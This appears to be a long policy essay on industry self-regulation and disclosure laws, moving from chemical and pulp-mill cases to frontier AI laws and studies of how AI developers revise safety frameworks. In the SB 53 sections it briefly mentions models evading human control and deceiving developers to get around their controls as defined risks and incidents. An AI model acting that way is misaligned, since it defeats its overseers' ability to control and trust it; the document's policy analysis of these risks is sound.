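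An invented example shows when such a threat can work anyway. Ten companies face a law that would cost each of them $30 million. Legislators will drop it if at least six companies cut their pollution voluntarily, which costs $20 million each. If exactly six have agreed, any one that pulled out would save $20 million but trigger the law and pay $30 million, so all six stay in. The agreement holds even though the other four companies are free riders, which pay nothing and still escape the law.

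Now suppose the companies think there is only an even chance that legislators would act. A company that pulls out saves $20 million and expects to lose $15 million, so the agreement collapses. In this example it survives only if

probability of the law × cost of the law > cost of cutting pollution

which requires a probability above two thirds. Even with a certain threat, the companies may never reach an agreement. If nobody else is cutting pollution, one company gains nothing by starting, so somebody has to bring the six together. Trade associations can do that.

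In a theoretical study that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger discuss, Dawson and Segerson similarly conclude that a critical number of companies will cut their pollution to keep a programme credible, while others free-ride. The European paper and PVC agreements that Héritier and Eckert studied, which needed at least a weak threat of legislation, are also consistent with this.

European regulators may be able to make threats of stricter rules more believable. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain that policymaking in Europe and Japan allows agencies to use such threats to get companies to adopt a voluntary programme. Responsible Care, by contrast, came from an industry trying to repair its image after a disaster.

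The effect of a threatened law also depends on what legislators can see. If they can tell only whether a company belongs to a programme, the threat gives it a reason to join but not to change its conduct. Givel read previously confidential documents from the chemical industry's association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Under a disclosure duty, the threat of a stricter law can likewise lead companies to submit complete filings without changing their conduct, unless the filings would reveal that they hadn't changed.

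### Surveillance and explicit threats

A threat against a particular company may have a different effect from one against its whole industry. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when a facility that had formally committed to regulating itself went on to improve its compliance.

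Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to look for their own violations if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Follow-through was also more likely when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel interpret this as evidence that enforcement can support or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who promises to look for violations because she thinks it is right may keep looking after the inspector leaves, but a manager who only wanted to avoid a fine has little reason to continue once the threat is gone.

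Another explanation is that the facilities regulators threaten have probably given them cause. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to keep their commitments. Their analysis controls for past compliance, but a regulator may know things about a facility that aren't in its record.

The finding on threats need not contradict the European evidence, in which the threat of law made agreements work, because the threats were different. The European companies faced a possible future law that would apply to all of them, and no official was accusing any one of them of breaking the rules. The American facilities were also already working under a law with real penalties, whether or not anyone mentioned the penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. The practical lesson is that regulators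 should inspect often and not use threats to extract promises.

Self-regulation also worked least well for the companies that most needed it. This is a concern because, according to *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian report on Responsible Care, the majority's voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the minority of free riders to comply as well.

### Pulp mills and their neighbours

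Some companies do more than the law requires even when no industry programme requires it. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*. They chose mills that all used the same technology, so that differences in pollution would be easier to explain, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others.

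On average, the mills released 37 percent of the water pollutants their permits allowed. Managers often explained such behaviour by citing a "social licence", meaning that a mill can operate only while its neighbours and the wider public accept it. One mill had spent $13 million on an odour control system that no law required. "The driver is to pacify the community," a manager said. Complaints about the mill had fallen from more than 300 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview.

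Some mills may over-comply simply to leave a margin of safety, so that a breakdown doesn't push them over a legal limit. The 37 percent therefore can't be taken as a measure of social pressure.

A comparison of two mills in the same American state is more persuasive. Both were subject to the same laws and agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups closely monitored the water around it. The other was the main employer in a small town far from any city. The city mill had an exemplary environmental record, while the small-town mill had a relatively poor one, even though its owner was a larger company with more money.

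Gunningham and his co-authors stress that communities cannot enforce a social licence directly and have to work through the law or the market. In New Zealand, a statute gave individuals the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit, and one mill faced 169 submissions. A manager there who ignored the neighbours risked years of delay. In Canada, a province published a scorecard of companies' environmental performance and major infringements. One interviewee called it "a pretty effective tool" because the public was harder to satisfy than the regulators.

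It is difficult to credit social pressure with any particular improvement. In British Columbia, the highest level of chlorinated pollutants from any mill fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998. Greenpeace had organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some customers were demanding chlorine-free pulp. But the province had also passed a rule in 1991 that required mills to eliminate these discharges by the end of 2002. American mills, which had no such rule and mostly sold less to Europe, improved much less.

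The same three researchers, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, give regulation more of the credit in *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, which looks further back. They conclude that stricter legal requirements and growing political pressure brought large improvements at these mills over 30 years and made the mills more alike. Social pressure seems to better explain how far some mills went beyond that.

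Neighbours also didn't need a report to know that a pulp mill smelled. Gunningham and his co-authors found that social pressure may be much weaker when people can't detect the harm or trace it to a particular business. Scientists found dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, in shellfish near one of the mills, but Gunningham's team thinks this set off protests only because the public had already heard how dangerous it was. A disclosure duty could in principle alert people to harms they can't detect, but it would need readers who understood the chemical's name and a public already inclined to worry about it.

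Even visible pollution didn't always make a mill clean up. One Canadian mill left unsightly waste drying on a riverbank and ignored complaints, confident that the residents had too little political or legal influence to hurt it. Companies also faced financial limits. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and got its chlorinated emissions well below what the rules eventually required. Then pulp prices fell, the mill had much larger capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999.

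Small firms feel less of this pressure because a little-known company has little reputation to lose. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs* draws on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, and finds that social pressures were generally weak and that traditional regulation remained essential.

### When courts and investors accept the form

Communities can also enforce the wrong norm. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, special offices and internal grievance procedures, which personnel professionals recommended and employers copied from each other. King and Lenox mention Edelman's early finding that more visible organisations were more likely to adopt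 grievance procedures.

The policies were visible evidence of good intentions, whether or not they made promotions fairer. In later work with colleagues, Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept the policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked. In effect, the regulated organisations had helped to write the law that applied to them. The US Supreme Court encouraged this in 1998, when it ruled that employers can sometimes defend against a harassment claim by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

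Some deference is sensible, because a good grievance procedure can stop harassment sooner than a court can. Court rulings also show how judges reason, not how much discrimination takes place at work. But Edelman's argument points to a danger for disclosure duties that only loosely define an adequate report. If companies settle on thin reports, a court that later has to decide what is adequate may look at what everyone else files. The penalty would then remain in law but no longer threaten a company whose report is as thin as its competitors'. King and Lenox describe a similar risk with Responsible Care, since a company sued for environmental damage could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

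Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to state whether they follow a non-binding British code of good corporate governance, which recommends, for instance, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company can ignore a recommendation if it explains why, an option that is meant to prevent empty conformity. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations.

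Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied the earlier years of this "comply or explain" rule. They found that compliance with the code increased over time, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations.

The rise in compliance is encouraging because some of it involved real changes, such as having two people in two jobs, which a company can't easily fake. The companies weren't necessarily better run, since one with a good reason to depart from the code may have conformed anyway to avoid an argument. The poor explanations are more worrying for disclosure, because investors are about as attentive an audience as any disclosure duty has. They can see at a glance whether a company complied, but to judge an explanation they have to read it and know something about the business. If few investors do that, a company gains little by writing a good one.

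### What cases chosen for their interest can show

In the cases where a community enforced its norms, someone outside the company could check its conduct, and one member's failure could seriously hurt the rest or bring in someone with power over that member. In its first decade, Responsible Care had no independent check, and members had little to fear from the programme. The pulp mills' neighbours could notice pollution from their own homes, but they achieved much more when a statute or a customer gave them some leverage.

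These conditions are plausible, but the cases weren't a random sample, which limits what they can show. Rees wrote about nuclear power because its safety had been transformed. Suppose 40 industries adopt codes, and ten of them have a strong regulator in the background. Four of those ten succeed, and the other 36 industries fail. A scholar who studied only the four successes would find a strong regulator every time. She would be right that it mattered, but she would miss the six industries that had one and still failed.

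The industries available to study are already a selected group. Nash explains that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Evidence from these industries may not apply to an industry that nobody is angry with, where managers have less reason to fear other companies' mistakes.

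Gunningham and his co-authors guarded against the problem better than most. They chose three mills for their excellent reputations, two for their average or poor ones, and most of the rest for their location. They still had to rely heavily on managers' accounts of their own motives. A manager who says she installed equipment for the neighbours' sake may also have been expecting a stricter permit, and she may not know which reason mattered more. The researchers had pollution figures but found no meaningful way to quantify the social pressure on each mill.

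Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, though Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* records one newcomer that did. If others stay out, it may soon be possible for the first time to compare American reactors that answer only to the NRC with those that also answer to INPO. But serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to learn anything from the difference.

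## Frontier AI laws: what is disclosed, who reads it and who can punish

Like nuclear operators, developers of the most capable AI models are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict new laws for all the others. They now have legal duties to disclose how they manage the risk of such a disaster. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The EU has been able to enforce its own rules since August 2026.

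### What California requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

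A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and sets no minimum standard. A developer that never uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so, much as a British company can lawfully state that it has done nothing about slavery.

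A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

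The public doesn't see everything:

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | Everyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report | On or before a model's release | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
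| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another authority in an emergency |
| Employee's warning | At any time | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |
| State's summaries of incidents and warnings | Yearly from January 2027 | The legislature and governor, without names |

"Internal use" means a developer's own use of a model, for example to write code, possibly long before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Outsiders can't test such a model, so the confidential summaries may be the only account of it that leaves the company. The summaries, incident reports and employees' warnings are all exempt from California's public records law.

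The incident reports will leave out most near misses. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death. If thieves copy a developer's model and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have to judge for themselves whether an event qualifies.

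### A fine for breaking one's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and the state can fine a developer that breaks the rules it set for itself. If the framework promises a particular test before every release, skipping the test is a violation even if the developer has published every required document.

This gives the framework more force than a British slavery statement, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a specific commitment is easier to break than a vague one. A developer can also lawfully drop a commitment by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, a weakness it shares with London's "comply or explain" code.

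The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It covers missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false or misleading statements, and breaches of the framework. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Only large developers can face this penalty. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. New York and Illinois have the same gap. For these smaller developers, the duty is close to the rare case of a law with no penalty and hardly any readers, although California's general unfair competition law may still apply to them.

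A $1 million fine is small for the companies that can receive it. It is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the lowest annual revenue at which the penalty applies, and a company with that revenue takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in the same amount in about 10.5 minutes.

A small fine may still be enough to get developers to file, because a developer that already writes system cards spends little extra to comply. It is much less likely to change a release decision. Suppose a framework requires another week of testing, and the delay would cost the developer $70 million in sales. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out that the developer had skipped the testing, a single $1 million fine would be far less than the lost sales. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them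 and, unlike the American law on clinical trials, no daily fine.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York cut the maximum penalties in the first version of its RAISE Act by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

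The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties. Its main addition is an office, funded by developers and housed in the state's Department of Financial Services, that can write further reporting rules. New York also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, which might make it easier to challenge a framework that lacks detail.

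Illinois requires independent audits, which have no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with the law's main requirements, including that it follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

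The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so the Act regulates conduct as well as disclosure. Developers send much of the paperwork to the European Commission's AI Office rather than publishing it.

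| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and transparency reports | The same, and a list of registered developers | The same as New York, and redacted audits | Summaries of training data and some risk documents |
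| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Official reader | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Outside verification | None required | None required | Yearly audit | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
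| Who can impose or seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Whistleblower protection | In the law | Not in the law | In the law | Under a separate directive |

For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A large maximum can still go unused, as the FDA's daily fines have.

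GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three state laws appear coordinated and together move the United States towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The Center also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as companies did with European privacy law. If they do, Illinois's audits could have effects well beyond the state.

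The American laws change less for developers than this might suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of those frameworks is poor evidence that the law had any effect.

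### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could preempt, or override, all three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

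The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override state AI laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

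The administration can also stop a state law before it passes. In early 2026, a Utah House committee voted without dissent for a bill much like California's. The White House then told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. As introduced, it would also have barred states from adding their own obligations in these areas. In November Trahan published an outline under which the federal law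 would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may now proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A law still doesn't look imminent. Keith (2026) describes a panel in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* where two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

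This uncertainty weakens the threat of future regulation. A chemical company in 1990 could expect more scandals to bring more regulation. An AI developer might face stricter federal rules in 2027, or Congress might cancel the rules it already faces. A company that expects the second outcome has less reason to improve its practices before the law requires it.

### Who could read the filings, and what they could do

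The public documents are hard for any reader to compare because each developer defines its own danger thresholds and tests. If one reports that its model is below "level 3" for biological weapons and another that its model is not "high risk", a reader can't tell which model is safer. None of these laws creates a common grade like the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants post in their windows. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries, which should make the information easier to collect but won't standardize the thresholds.

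*Business customers* can switch to another developer, and they can understand the sections on intended uses and restrictions. But a company choosing a model for its call centre probably cares most about price and performance. Catastrophic harms would fall largely on people who aren't the developer's customers. Even a bank that fears AI-assisted hacking gains little protection by avoiding a risky model, because hackers can still use it.

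*Investors* have more reason to read, since a catastrophe could destroy the value of their shares, and they can pay analysts to explain the technical parts. They can also press a developer to change, at least when it needs money. It is less clear whether they would press for more caution or less, since an investor who reads about a long safety test may worry that a competitor will release its model first. Large investors in a private company can also ask for information directly, so they depend less on what it publishes.

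*Insurers* would be a good audience if they carried enough of the risk, because they can raise premiums or refuse cover. Nuclear insurers reportedly use confidential plant grades to make these decisions. However, insurers have no long record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate premiums, and none of the three state laws requires developers to buy insurance. An insurer that did offer cover could demand much better information than a public summary.

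*Staff* are the only readers on this list who can compare a filing with what happened. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. An employee can sue over retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

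SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only some employees, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to the press. Other employees, such as a sales engineer who happens to see a skipped test, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Staff who own shares in the company or believe in its mission may also be reluctant to report problems, though some of the strongest believers may be the most willing to object.

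*Outside evaluators* understand the tests better than any other outsider, so they could point out that a developer tested a model too briefly or used a weak method. But SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, and does not require it to use any. An evaluator who needs early access to the developer's next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

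*Journalists and campaigners* can compare a framework with its previous version and publicise a broken promise. This is probably the most useful thing an outsider can do with the public documents, because it doesn't require developers to use a common scale. But journalists and campaigners rarely learn what happened inside the company unless an employee tells them or the developer admits it. They can't sue for the penalties, but they can complain to the attorney general. Any member of the public can also report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

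Outsiders also can't be sure which developers have to file. California has no register, and whether a developer is covered depends on how much computing power it used, which outsiders usually can't observe. As with New York's hiring law, they therefore can't calculate what share of those covered comply. California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem, since SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers and can fine those that fail to register $1,000 a day. The lists should help, but they will omit any developer that ignores the duty to register.

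### Do developers form a regulated community?

The developers may be the most attentive readers. They understand the tests, they want to know what their competitors' models can do, and each could suffer if another causes a disaster. They also have a trade body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

People also move between the developers, the researchers who study them and the officials who read their filings. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. By the time it appeared, one of its authors had joined the California office that receives the filings, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread norms between organisations, but they can also make regulators more sympathetic to the industry,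 as Ayres and Braithwaite feared.

The developers lack a way to discipline each other. The nuclear industry's institute inspects its members and can bring in the government regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, which companies join voluntarily, mainly shares information and publishes guidance. Competition is also fiercer than it was among regulated utilities, so a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't.

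Rivalry between developers could partly substitute for a disciplinary body, though. A developer has a strong incentive to read a competitor's transparency report closely and to tell a journalist or the attorney general about any false claim in it. But doing so risks retaliation, and if every developer's framework is thin, none of them gains by criticizing another's for being thin.

In that case the community could enforce a low standard. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry decides what those are. With so few developers, a handful of similar documents would be enough to create a consensus. Courts might then accept that standard too, as Edelman found judges did with employers' grievance procedures.

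### Trust but verify

The main argument for laws of this kind is that nobody knows which safety rules will suit models that don't exist yet. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed "trust but verify" in 2025 to address this problem, and SB 53 follows much of its advice.

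According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the developers' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. On this view, SB 53 could succeed without changing any developer's conduct in its first years, as long as it produced good evidence for the next law.

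An obvious objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test a model, and it requires no audit. Developers choose the thresholds, carry out the assessments and write the summaries that the state receives. If those summaries are too optimistic, they could mislead legislators as well as the public, which would make the next law worse.

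A developer that lies risks a penalty and exposure by its own staff, as defenders can point out. But it can still honestly report the results of a weak test that was never likely to find a problem. The defenders' better reply is that the approach is unfinished. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

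Illinois's audits are the first attempt by an American state to fill this gap, but they may not fill much of it. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework, but need not judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promised little and did it would probably pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which worries Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that Keith covered that lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure and against which standard. His members would benefit from delay, but he is right about the need for a standard, because an audit is hard to fail without one.

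People disagree about whether enough qualified auditors exist. Didech, an Illinois legislator who defended the requirement, pointed to a growing number of specialist firms and to the large accounting companies, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The accounting companies know how to check whether an organisation follows its procedures, but they may not be able to tell when a test for biological weapons knowledge is too easy.

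The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the government license competing verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that it would let methods improve without Congress having to rewrite the law. The threat of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to be strict that Illinois's auditors don't have. But developers would still prefer a lenient verifier, and the government might not learn that a verifier was too lenient until after a catastrophe. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early.

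It will be hard to measure whether audits make developers safer. If developers adopt Illinois's standard everywhere, there will be no unaudited large developers to compare them with, and smaller ones differ in too many other ways. Researchers may have to rely on which problems auditors find in the first year and whether developers have fixed them by the second.

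## Measurements of what AI developers disclose and change

Researchers can study developers' published documents without waiting for audits. Several groups have scored these documents or tracked how they changed, mostly while publication was voluntary. Their results offer a baseline for judging the new laws.

### Who kept the Seoul pledge

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had published a safety framework. Another 13 had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to produce one by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that kept the pledge and six that didn't, including the French developer Mistral.

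That is two in three, about the same as the share of American clinical trials that eventually had results on the registry under a law whose fines went unused. A voluntary pledge seems to have done as well as an unenforced duty, but the comparison is biased in the pledge's favor. Companies could choose whether to sign the pledge, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never did, whereas the trials law also covers those who don't want to report results.

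### What the frameworks promise

A company could keep the Seoul pledge with a framework that committed it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

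Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. It describes practices that older industries took decades to develop. It may be fairer to compare developers with each other. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

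The frameworks are often vague about the commitments that could burden developers most. None scored above 50 percent on halting development when safeguards fall short. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are unjustifiable. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards can loosen another's.

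SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

Rankings depend heavily on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, while other assessments also consider safety research and the documents that developers publish with each model.

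The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of these broader assessments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators, including safety tests, whistleblower policies and military work. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the panel reached its grades.

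The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could do badly on this indicator while being completely open about its models. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so although Anthropic and OpenAI lead both framework assessments, the index's result doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's.

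### Changes that developers don't announce

A framework's score applies only until the developer revises the framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how much readers could learn about a revision from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

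Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence with the same force is not. Each material change then falls into one of three groups:

- *Announced*: the developer's account would tell a reader that this commitment changed and in which direction.
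- *Partially announced*: the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- *Silent*: the account doesn't identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

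Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 contained 27 material changes. The company announced 14, partially announced 10 and did not mention 3. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which counts the partially announced ones, is 13/27, or 48 percent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 3/27, or 11 percent. A reader of the company's account could find where nearly all the changes were made but would learn the substance of only about half.

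Google DeepMind's revision had the lowest strict rate of the eight that came with such an account. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent on the strict reading and 30 percent on the lenient one.

These averages leave out the developers' worst and best practices. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, and counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 percent. Anthropic published redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these redlines in full and found that it showed all five material changes. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0.

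### Weaker commitments and new ones

Most material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306, or 75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The earliest frameworks, from 2023, changed in a similar way. The first version of Anthropic's policy and the beta version of OpenAI's contained 114 commitments in total, and the next versions that Zhu traced weakened, removed or moved 77 of them.

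One of the weaker commitments concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement called its thresholds "sharpened". An outsider could at least have argued about whether the rate of progress had doubled from 2020–2024, but would find it much harder to judge whether it had substantially accelerated from an unspecified period.

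The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that frameworks became weaker overall. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. Neither figure is weighted by importance, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as a promise to review a document every year.

Developers were also less likely to announce weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, because a company that displays its policies to outsiders has a reason to advertise additions and keep quiet about cuts. But changelog writers may just be keener to describe their new ideas, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The comparison also includes only 54 strengthenings, and the pattern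 was reversed in Anthropic's first revision.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, which may have been the most important weakening. This change was widely known, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Yet 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A high silent revision rate therefore means that readers can't rely on the changelog, but it doesn't mean that the developer hid its biggest changes.

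### A single author and AI coders

Zhu, the study's only author, was also the only person who coded the documents. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the first coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, along with a sample of the rest. Further runs of Claude served as reliability checks. Agreement between runs suggests that Claude applied the rules consistently, but all the runs could share a mistake.

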